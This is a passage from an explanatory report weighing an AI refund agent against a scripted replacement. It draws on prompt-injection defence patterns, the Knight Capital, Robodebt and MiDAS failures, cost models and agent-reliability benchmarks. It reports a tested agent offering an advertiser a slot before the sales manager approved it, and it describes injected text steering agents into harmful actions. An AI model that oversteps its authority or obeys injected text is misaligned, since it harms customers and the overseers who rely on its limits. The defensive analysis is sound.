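Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try, while a proof can cover all of them. For the refund script, a useful property to prove would be that for every item *i* and every possible sequence of requests,

total refunded(*i*) ≤ price paid(*i*)

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of such an argument. An AI can write the proof without anyone having to trust the AI, because the checker will reject a faulty step. People still have to trust the statement being proved and its assumptions, for instance that the payment system never carries out the same instruction twice.

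A proof can't show that the retailer chose the right rule, or that there is a kettle in the parcel.

There is little evidence on proofs for everyday business programs. Trooskens and colleagues cite Astrogator, a 2025 system that could verify correct code in 83% of cases, and they leave proofs about their own programs to future work. The retailer might reasonably prove one or two properties about money and rely on tests for the rest. A payment system that refuses a second refund for the same item would give the retailer much of the same protection with less effort.

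### A model for one narrow step

Some customers will keep sending emails however good the form is. The retailer can use a model to read each email and fill in the form, while ordinary code does everything else. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) and *LLM-as-Code* (2026) both propose this division, in which the program controls when the model runs and enforces the rules itself instead of prompting the model to follow them.

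Giving the model a smaller job doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. On the invoices that text-matching rules couldn't handle, fixed code that called a model only to extract fields got 80.0% of the key fields right, the same as a model that handled the whole invoice, though both still got about one in five wrong. The fixed code did better on individual invoice lines (80.4% against 74.5%).

#### Two ways to keep a model from acting on injected text

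In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that someone will manage to manipulate the model. Once the model has read untrusted text, the rest of the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never receives the action's output. A customer-service model might choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to the password settings. Because the model never reads the order record, text hidden there can't affect it. A manipulative customer can only steer the model towards another action on the list, so every action must be safe for any customer to trigger.

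The plan-then-execute pattern gives the model more freedom. The model may read the results of its actions, but it has to commit to a list of actions first. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third action or change the address, but it can change what the email says, because the plan fixes the actions but not all of their inputs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter version in which software checks the plan against security policies before anything runs.

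Even a fixed list of harmless-looking actions can be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Plan-then-execute would do little for the refund desk. It protects against text that the model reads after making its plan, but here the customer's email is the request itself, so the model would read an attacker's words before planning anything. The action-selector pattern fits better. The retailer can restrict the model further by writing the whole plan in code and leaving it only the form to fill in:

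```
when an email arrives:
    the model reads it and fills in:
        order number, item, reason (from the form's list),
        seemed dangerous (yes / no / unclear)
    if a field is empty or has a value not on the form:   send email to clerk
    if "seemed dangerous" is "yes" or "unclear":          send email to clerk, urgent
    send the customer a link to the filled-in form
    when the customer signs in, corrects it and submits:  run the refund script
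```

An email that tells the model to pay £500 achieves nothing, because the form has no field for an amount. If an attacker manipulates the model, the worst result is a form that the attacker could have filled in by hand, and the script checks it like any other. The model has no tools, so it can't delete a case record or look up a stranger's address.

#### Why a wrong field can still cause harm

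Suppose a customer writes that the kettle "gave me a bit of a tingle" and asks for a refund, and the model enters "no" under "seemed dangerous". The entry is valid, so the code accepts it, the script issues the refund, and nobody is told that the kettle may be giving electric shocks. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checks on the format of a model's output catch a missing or malformed value but not a plausible wrong one.

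Their sample program, which decides whether a health insurer will cover a drug, shows how easy it is to put a check in the wrong place. A model extracts facts from the patient's notes, and the code calls for human review if the blood sugar reading is implausible. But the program doesn't use that reading to make its decision. It approves anyone the model marked as having type 2 diabetes, and a test for implausible numbers wouldn't show that the mark is wrong.

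The retailer should therefore start with the fields where errors can do the most damage. It could leave the question about danger blank on the form, so that the customer must answer it, and still use the model's answer to flag urgent emails. A clerk could also read a random sample of the emails in which the model found no danger. If the clerk found 2 real reports in a sample of 500, the retailer could roughly estimate how many the model had missed in the rest.

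Some of the agent's other hazards that come from using a learned model remain in a milder form. The model may read the same email differently on different days, or after its supplier updates it. The retailer can keep a few hundred old emails with their correct fields and run them through the model again after each update, which is much easier than testing an agent that can take its actions in any order.

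### Salesforce's move to scripted control

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, many of them for customer service. In its earlier version, a language model made every decision during the conversation, including which action to take next. According to Salesforce, small differences in the input or the model version could lead to different actions on identical requests, so a workflow that passed its tests might behave differently in use. Agents sometimes returned to steps the customer had already finished. Even a simple exchange took at least three calls to the model.

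A new version, generally available since February 2026, lets companies write part of an agent's behaviour as code in a language called Agent Script. The platform runs that code without the model and calls the model only where the script contains an instruction in plain language. Salesforce advises companies to put every decision in code where possible because, it says, telling a model in its prompt to "always run" an action is only a suggestion.

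In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code makes the transfer tool available to the model only after checking the accounts, the amount and the limit. Salesforce warns companies never to let the model set the variable that makes the tool available. At a refund desk, that variable would be the return scan, which should come from the warehouse system and never from the model's reading of an email that says "I've sent it back".

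Kharrat and van Leuken place Agent Script at the top of six levels of control over an agent. At the lowest level, the model chooses freely among its actions. The second level adds written instructions, and the next three add company data, stored variables and links to other business software. In the hierarchy of controls, the written instructions resemble an administrative control, and a scripted gate is an engineering control.

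Salesforce sells the new version and publishes no error rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell from its account how much safer the agents became. The account is still useful evidence that the problems were real, since a company that sells AI agents has little reason to exaggerate their unreliability. The model also has a larger role in Agentforce than in the narrow design above, since it usually still sorts requests, chooses among the tools available to it and writes the replies.

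Scripted checks can also fail to run. Agent Script has a block of code for checks after the model responds, but the platform skips it if a company sets an action's output to go straight to the customer. Salesforce documents this behaviour and recommends moving essential logic to the block that runs before the model's next step. A retailer using the platform should check a refund before the payment action becomes available, because a check after payment would be too late even if it ran.

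## Hazards that fixed automation keeps or creates

Chemists call it a regrettable substitution when the replacement for a harmful substance turns out to be about as harmful. The usual example is the switch from bisphenol A to bisphenol S in thermal paper. Manufacturers could truthfully describe the new paper as free of bisphenol A, although it may have posed much the same hazard.

Assessors now try to avoid this by comparing a substitute with the original on every hazard they can, including hazards that weren't the reason for the change. They typically rate each candidate for cancer, fertility, hormone effects, allergies, harm to fish and persistence in the environment. If nobody has tested a candidate for one of these effects, they record a gap and don't count it in the candidate's favour.

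A retailer that replaces its refund agent with a script could make the same mistake as the paper manufacturers. The script isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, but it may do harm in other ways. Knight Capital, Robodebt and MiDAS are well-documented failures of programs with no learned component.

### Knight Capital's order router

Srivastava and Sah used the 2012 loss of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, in their calculation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares.

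In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, but left the code on its servers. Two years later its programmers moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested Power Peg. Without that count, the function would send orders indefinitely. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

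On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, so trading continued. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made Power Peg run there too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident.

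Knight had also missed an earlier chance to look for weak controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system, but the SEC found that the firm had not broadly considered whether it could prevent wrong orders from its other systems.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

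Suppose someone earns A$13,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. They correctly report no income while claiming. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so they seem to have hidden A$500 of income in each fortnight they claimed. The rule gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have casual or occasional work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, adds that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

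The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The Federal Court noted many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

Robodebt lasted more than four years, even though the social services department's own lawyers had warned in late 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet left this out and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

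A tribunal later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who called it disheartening that the tribunal, the ombudsman and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

Judges have disagreed about how much officials knew. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The inquiry then made thousands of documents public. In 2026 another judge set aside the earlier settlement orders, called the continuation of the scheme after 2017 "clearly disreputable", and approved up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million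 already paid. Officials had received the advice and gone ahead, so better software would not have solved this problem.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar rule from October 2013 to August 2015. Its system, MiDAS, ran on if-then rules arranged in what the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* calls "logic trees", although a Bloomberg Law headline later called the system "faulty AI". If an employer reported pay only as a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Anyone who had claimed benefits during that quarter could then appear to have worked and claimed at the same time.

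MiDAS next sent the person a questionnaire. Someone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, automatically received a finding of deliberate fraud. So did someone who explained the claim by ticking "I needed the money", even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. For amounts of $500 or more, the penalty was usually four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who sued, had received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

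The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that officials later re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

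That makes about 44,000 reversals. The 93% figure that also circulates comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). In most of the reversals, the person had received too much in benefits but had not intended fraud, so neither percentage means that the state owed all these people money. The program could calculate an overpayment but could not determine intent.

Many people never learned of the accusation. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old and used whatever address was on file. Letters often came back as undeliverable, but MiDAS kept sending more to the same addresses. The emails told people to check their online account without mentioning fraud. Claimants had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal, but these safeguards were little use to people who didn't know they had been accused. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals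 court still relied partly on them when it held two supervisors immune from the remaining claims.

Staff provided a weak check because they could decide cases with the same logic trees. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that, in an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of reversals included averaged wages. A consultant had recommended automation as a way to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, though their hesitation had probably protected some innocent people.

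### How one wrong rule spreads

Robodebt and MiDAS applied a wrong rule identically to everyone it covered. People make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 refund requests a month and its clerks independently get 2% of them wrong. It can expect about 200 mistakes every month, and the number will rarely go far above or below that. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a script contains a wrong rule, which would affect a fifth of all requests. The expected number of mistakes is the same,

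0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 200

but the real number will be either 0 or 2,000. The average hides the risk that matters most. An agent probably falls somewhere between the clerks and the script, since every copy of a model can share a misjudgement but may not repeat it in every case.

Identical mistakes are, however, easier to find and reverse. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Michigan's reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. If an agent had decided these cases with slightly different reasoning each time, reviewers would have had to reopen them one by one.

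All three programs also lacked feedback. Under one of the conditions for safe control that Dobbe takes from Leveson's work, a controller must be able to find out the state of whatever it controls. Knight's router didn't receive the information that customers' orders were already complete, although another part of the system had it. MiDAS had no record that its letters were coming back. Robodebt used tax records that couldn't show what a person had earned in a given fortnight.

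Knight was losing its own money and stopped its program within an hour. In the other two cases, the losses fell on people with little power while the mistakes brought money in, and the programs ran for 22 months and more than four years. Three cases can't establish a rule, but a refund desk has the same imbalance. The loss appears in the retailer's accounts if the script pays too many claims, but refusing too many saves the retailer money, and some customers give up. The retailer should therefore check a sample of refusals especially carefully.

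### What happens to the exceptions

Some of the hazards of replacement fall on staff. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial plants automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave operators with the rest, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand become slower and less accurate, but they have to take over when something unusual has already happened. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may do well only because they learned the job before automation, which their successors won't have done.

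Before the script, clerks at the refund desk saw every request. Now, out of 400 requests like those in the retailer's coverage sample, they see only the 60 exceptions. These are the hardest cases, and a new clerk has to learn from them without knowing what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge's remedies for plants included a short period of manual control in each shift. Each week, the retailer could have clerks decide 20 randomly chosen routine cases before they see the script's answers. This would keep the clerks in practice and test the script.

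An agent that handles routine claims would affect the clerks' skills in the same way as the script. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a reason to leave the work to people, but not a reason to choose the agent over the script.

Staff can also struggle when there are too many exceptions. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how demand for help forced the department to hire short-term employees without the necessary expertise. During some periods, the department's letters didn't include a phone number. Before switching on its script, the retailer should estimate how many exceptions will arrive in the busiest week of January and check that enough trained clerks will be at work.

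### When the surroundings change

A script that was correct when written can be wrong a year later, even if nobody has changed it. Suppose the warehouse buys new scanners that write the month before the day. A parcel delivered on 20 February and scanned on 5 March gets the scan date 03/05, which the refund script reads as 3 May. The return took 13 days, but the script calculates 72 and refuses the refund.

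A parcel scanned on 25 March causes much less trouble. There is no month 25, so the script can't read the date and sends the case to a clerk, who may then discover what has happened. The dangerous failures are those in which the wrong value still looks valid, because the script doesn't flag them.

Knight's failure was partly of this kind. Knight had given the flag a new meaning, but the eighth server still had the old code. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Every night, the retailer can similarly compare the refunds it has paid with the value of the parcels it has scanned. It can also set the payment system to stop if an hour's refunds exceed, for example, three times the usual total. An alert is less reliable than an automatic stop because it can go unread, as Knight's 97 emails did. If the retailer uses an alert, it should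 go to a named person with the authority to switch the script off.

These checks would help less with wrong refusals, which reduce the total paid. The retailer could track the refusal rate to catch those. A jump from 4% to 15% in the week the warehouse changes its scanners would be hard to overlook.

### Working around the script

People often avoid a system that doesn't fit their work. At the Texas hospital in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, staff could still use the older needles, and the safer ones prevented fewer injuries than they had elsewhere. Similarly, if customers learn that choosing "something else" on the refund form means a week's wait for a clerk, some could choose "faulty" instead. The script would process their claims quickly, and the retailer's records would show a fault in a product that works.

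Clerks may also bypass the script. A clerk with a long queue of exceptions might paste customers' emails into a chatbot on a personal account and copy its decisions into the system. The retailer would then have a language model back in its refund process, with no tests or logs, and its managers might not know. The clerk would also be sending customers' addresses to an outside company. The chatbot couldn't pay anyone directly, but a busy clerk who accepts most of its answers would provide little protection against its mistakes.

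A ban would be an administrative control, so it would depend on clerks obeying it. The retailer would do better to find out why clerks need the help. The script may be sending them hundreds of simple cases that one more rule could settle, or they may need an approved tool that can only summarise long emails.

### Whether an agent would notice

A script follows its rules even when the result is absurd. With the new scanners, a parcel delivered on 10 April and scanned on 4 June appears to have come back on 6 April, four days before the customer received it. The current refund script would pay, because minus four is less than 30. It should refuse, because the parcel actually came back 55 days after delivery. A clerk would see at once that something was wrong, and a capable agent probably would too.

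This is a serious argument for agents. One extra line in the script would send negative numbers to a clerk, but a developer has to think of adding it. Developers can't foresee every absurd case, and a language model has enough general knowledge to recognise many that they miss. It might flag an invoice for 4,000 kettles from a shop that normally orders 40, while a script with no quantity limit would pay it.

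Direct evidence on which system catches more absurd cases is hard to find. None of the comparisons by Průcha, Schulz, Hendriks and their colleagues planted such cases among ordinary ones and counted how many each system caught. Hendriks's ticket kiosk comparison comes closest. Its best models beat the script on questions that needed judgement, but answering an unusual question is different from spotting a bad record. In Michigan, reviewers reversed a smaller share of the cases that had gone to an investigator than of the others, which might suggest that judgement helped. However, the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to investigators, and the investigators were people, so the result may not apply to AI agents.

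But an agent can notice a strange remark in an email because it interprets whatever text it receives, and this also exposes it to prompt injection. It may also be inconsistent, questioning one invoice and paying a similar one the next day. If a manager tells it to apply a bad rule, it may well obey. An agent instructed to average people's income could have produced many of the same false debts.

In the worst failures, somebody had usually noticed the problem. Knight's senior staff watched the position grow. Government lawyers questioned averaging before Robodebt started, and the tribunal kept rejecting it. These cases lacked a person or mechanism that would stop the program. An agent that noticed the problem would have helped only if it could stop the program itself, or if someone with that power had listened.

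The retailer can get some of the benefit without giving an agent any power over money. After the script decides a case but before the payment goes out, a model could read the whole record, including the customer's comments, with permission only to hold the case for a clerk. If a fraudster manipulates the model into not holding a case, the script's own checks still apply. If the model holds too many cases, customers wait longer and clerks may start releasing cases without reading them, so the retailer should count how many held cases are real problems. The retailer could also plant some absurd cases and measure how many the model catches, which would supply the missing evidence for its own refund desk.

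### Telling removal from shifting

Replacing an agent with a script removes a hazard only if nobody is exposed to it any more. Otherwise, the replacement has kept the hazard, changed it or moved it elsewhere. The retailer can ask four questions about each hazard on its list and any new ones the script creates.

1. Who meets the hazard now? The answer should cover customers, clerks, suppliers and people who never dealt with the retailer, such as the next person to buy a faulty kettle.
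2. When do they meet it? Some hazards appear on the first day, and others only after a change in the warehouse or when experienced clerks have left.
3. How visible is it, and to whom? A mistake that only a customer can see needs an easy way for the customer to report it.
4. Can anyone undo the harm? The retailer should consider what happens to people while they wait, as well as whether it can return their money.

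Refunds may not undo the harm caused by a faulty automated system. Michigan refunded money to people its unemployment insurance system had wrongly accused. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that by then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and that many still fail credit checks. The $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people received final approval nearly nine years after the litigation began.

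The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would improve the answers to the last two questions. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when software makes decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts see the rules. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and that agencies generally not collect a debt while someone disputes it. A retailer could adopt most of these cheaply. For example, every automatic refusal could include the rule that the claim failed and a button that sends the case to a clerk.

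For the refund script, some of the answers might look like this:

| Hazard | Who meets it now | When | How visible | Can the retailer undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an email triggers a payment | Nobody, since the script doesn't read emails | Never | Not applicable | Not applicable | Removed |
| The rule counts 30 days from the wrong date | Customers with slow deliveries | From the first day | Poorly, because many won't complain | Mostly, by rerunning logged cases | Kept, and now the same for everyone |
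| The script misreads a new date format | Customers, and the retailer when it overpays | After a change in the warehouse | Poorly, unless someone watches the totals and refusals | Refusals yes, payments only sometimes | Created |
| Clerks misjudge unusual claims | Customers with exceptions | Increasingly, as clerks lose practice | Poorly, because each looks like a single mistake | Usually | Shifted |
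| A customer overlooks the form's question about danger | The next person to use that model of kettle | After the refund | Not at all until someone gets hurt | No | Shifted |

The retailer should deal with the hazard in the last row first, since it can pay a missed refund later but can't reverse an electric shock. It could ask the warehouse to test a sample of returned kettles regardless of what the customer wrote.

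## Comparing the agent and the replacement in numbers

Replacing the refund agent with a script removes some hazards and adds others, so the retailer can't tell from a list of hazards whether the change helped overall. For harms it can measure in money, the retailer can compare each system's expected yearly loss. This is the average amount the retailer would lose per year over a very long time if nothing changed.

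### A year of refunds

Routine errors are frequent enough to count, so the retailer can multiply their number by the average cost of each. Rare events, such as a large fraud, need their own probabilities and costs:

L = N × e × (1 − r) × c + Σ pⱼ × Sⱼ

Here N is the number of requests a year, e is the error rate, r is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c is the average cost of an error they miss. Each rare event j has a yearly probability pⱼ and a cost Sⱼ. The first part is Srivastava and Sah's formula applied to N decisions, with 1 − r as the probability that a failure causes harm.

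These figures are illustrative, and they are in dollars because most published agent costs are. Suppose the retailer gets 100,000 requests a year and an uncaught error costs $50. The agent gets 1% of requests wrong, and the clerks who approve its payments catch 60% of those errors, about the same share as Yan's participants stopped when they had to approve every action. There is also a 2% chance each year of a $2 million loss. For example, fraudsters might find wording that makes the agent pay and use it thousands of times over a holiday weekend.

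The script covers 85% of requests, the same share as in the retailer's sample of old cases, and gets 0.05% of the covered requests wrong. Clerks decide the exceptions and get 2% of them wrong. Each year there is a 1% chance that a bug spoils all the covered requests for a week.

| Source of loss | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: routine errors | 100,000 × 1% × 40% × $50 | $20,000 |
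| Agent: rare event | 2% × $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Agent: total | | $60,000 |
| Script: covered cases | 85,000 × 0.05% × $50 | $2,125 |
| Script: exceptions | 15,000 × 2% × $50 | $15,000 |
| Script: a spoiled week | 1% × (85,000 ÷ 52) × $50 | about $820 |
| Script: total | | about $17,900 |

Most of the script's loss comes from the clerks' decisions on exceptions. Reviewing difficult cases a second time would therefore help the retailer more than a more accurate script would.

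The script's advantage also depends on how quickly someone notices a bug. If the bug spoiled a year of covered cases instead of a week, its expected cost would rise from $820 to $42,500, and the script's total would be almost the same as the agent's. Robodebt's wrong rule lasted more than four years, although a bug that spoiled every case would be unlikely to last even one. The retailer should not assume that it would catch a bug within a week unless it monitors refusals as well as payments.

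The agent's figures are uncertain too. If the clerks caught only 13.6% of its errors, the same share as the testers in Anthropic's study, its routine errors would cost $43,200 instead of $20,000.

### Running costs

A clerk who earns $24 an hour and spends ten minutes on each exception costs $4 per case, or $60,000 a year for 15,000 exceptions, which equals the agent's total expected loss. The agent also has running costs. If a clerk takes half a minute to approve each decision, approval costs $20,000 a year, and model fees of ten cents a request would add $10,000.

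Srivastava and Sah define total cost as the expected loss plus the costs of automation and oversight. By that measure, the script costs $77,900 and the agent $90,000, so the script's advantage shrinks from about $42,000 to $12,000. A few weeks of a programmer's time would use up that $12,000 in the first year.

It is still better to show running costs separately from losses, because the retailer is certain to pay wages, whereas the losses are uncertain and fall partly on customers. In a single total, a saving on wages could hide an increase in harm to customers. When the retailer compares costs, it should include all the work that goes into a correct result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review effort, by the number of successes.

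### How much coverage the script needs

If x is the share of requests that the script covers, its expected loss in dollars is

2,500x + 100,000(1 − x) + 962x ≈ 100,000 − 96,538x

The three terms on the left are errors on covered cases, errors on exceptions, and the spoiled week. Setting the result equal to the agent's expected loss of $60,000 gives x ≈ 0.41, so the script's expected loss is lower if it covers more than about 41% of requests. Other assumptions about the agent give very different thresholds.

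| Agent's error rate | Agent's rare event | Agent's expected loss | Coverage the script needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% chance of $2 million | $60,000 | 41% |
| 1% | 2% chance of $100,000 | $22,000 | 81% |
| 1% | None | $20,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2% chance of $2 million | $42,000 | 60% |
| 0.1% | None | $2,000 | No coverage is enough |

The rare event accounts for most of the script's advantage. Without it, the script needs 83% coverage to match the agent. The retailer estimated 85%, but the estimate could be off by 3.5 points, so the retailer could not be confident that the script was better.

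The retailer could also keep the agent and limit the loss from the rare event. If the payment system stopped automatically before a fraud reached $100,000, the agent's expected loss would fall to $22,000, about $4,000 more than the script's. In this example, an engineering control around the agent provides most of the benefit of replacing it. The control would not limit losses that don't pass through the payment system, such as those from a leak of customers' addresses.

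A better model could make the agent the safer choice by this measure. If the agent got only 0.1% of requests wrong and had no rare event, it would lose $2,000 a year, while even a script that covered every request would lose about $3,500.

With the script at 85% coverage, the improved agent has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a $2 million event is below about 0.8% a year, or once in 125 years. The retailer can measure routine errors in a few weeks and expect them to fall as models improve. Watching one refund desk won't show how likely such a rare event is, so the retailer has to judge that probability from the agent's permissions and from incidents elsewhere.

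### One success and many

An agent that handles each request correctly 98% of the time has an 82% chance of getting ten in a row right, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. At 100,000 requests a year, the refund desk's agent would make five or six errors a day before review.

The 82% holds for ten requests picked at random. If the agent tries the same request ten times, the result depends on whether its failures are concentrated in certain requests. An agent that always fails on the same 2% of requests will get the other 98% right all ten times. If every request has the same 2% chance of failure on each try, the agent will get only about 82% of them right all ten times.

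Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. If an agent succeeds in c of n test runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For example, eight successes in ten runs give an estimate of 56/120, or 47%, for three successes in a row. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time in a single attempt but only 25% of the time in all eight attempts.

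Newer models show similar gaps on harder work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in a simulated company where other language models played their colleagues. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and checked the final state of the records. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers audit work.

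| Test | Model | One run | Every run | At least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, 3 runs (Barres and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% |
| Audits, 8 runs (*FinancialAuditBench*) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
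| Audits, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 were about equally good at the business tasks on a single attempt, but Astra's results were more consistent across repeated attempts. Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts and failed 147 in all 20. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and failed 31 every time, so its result on most tasks varied from one attempt to the next.

Failures are easier for a retailer to manage when they are concentrated in a few kinds of request, because testers can identify those requests and send them to a clerk. Until someone does, customers who make those requests get the wrong answer every time, as they would from a script with a wrong rule.

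None of these percentages can replace the 1% in the refund calculation. The tests are deliberately hard. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. On the easier retail part of the business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7% of attempts. A failure may also mean the agent didn't finish the job rather than that it paid the wrong person. In 96% of Claude Opus 5's failed attempts, the main problem was that it did not recover from something like a tool error or an unsuccessful look-up, and in only 2% was it a wrong change to the records.

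### Whether better models are more dependable

Average accuracy can improve faster than consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

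In the customer-service part of the study, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. This suggests that routine errors at a refund desk will keep falling, but the study doesn't include models from late 2026.

Barres and colleagues found that the newer models they tested were better at doing the work than at staying within their authority. In one task, the agent played a television programming director who had to move a show. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In the same way, a refund agent could promise a customer money before the warehouse has scanned the parcel.

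The three strongest setups passed 96.1% of the technical checks but 74.1% of those about keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. When models reasoned for longer, they had 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. A general index of model capability was also a poor predictor of which models would keep a confidence. A retailer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that makes a tenth as many routine errors is also a tenth as likely to overstep seriously.

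The results don't clearly support replacing agents with people either, because professionals who did some of the same simulated workdays scored about as badly as the average agent on discretion and much worse on the technical work. These professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, so experienced clerks would probably do better.

Agents also have trouble recognising when to pass a case on. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a group of analytical tasks labelled "divert". Only two of 13 agents got every decision right in all three attempts on at least one of these tasks. If the retailer wants its agent to send unusual claims to a clerk, it should test that ability separately.

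### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system has a true error rate of p, and each test case is an independent draw from the requests it will meet. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the refund script's error rate is no higher than 0.05%, the retailer needs 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 cases without an error. If the script makes one error, the retailer needs about 9,500 cases in all.

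Small tests can easily miss rare failures. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt safety test with no harmful outputs, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

A script can process 6,000 old cases in minutes, but its decisions have to be checked against correct answers. If the clerks who decided those cases got 2% wrong, about 120 of the recorded answers are wrong, while a script that just meets the target would make about three mistakes. The retailer should have a second person examine every case in which the script and the record differ, and a sample of those in which they agree. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

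The choice of cases matters for an agent as well. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of a measured success rate as

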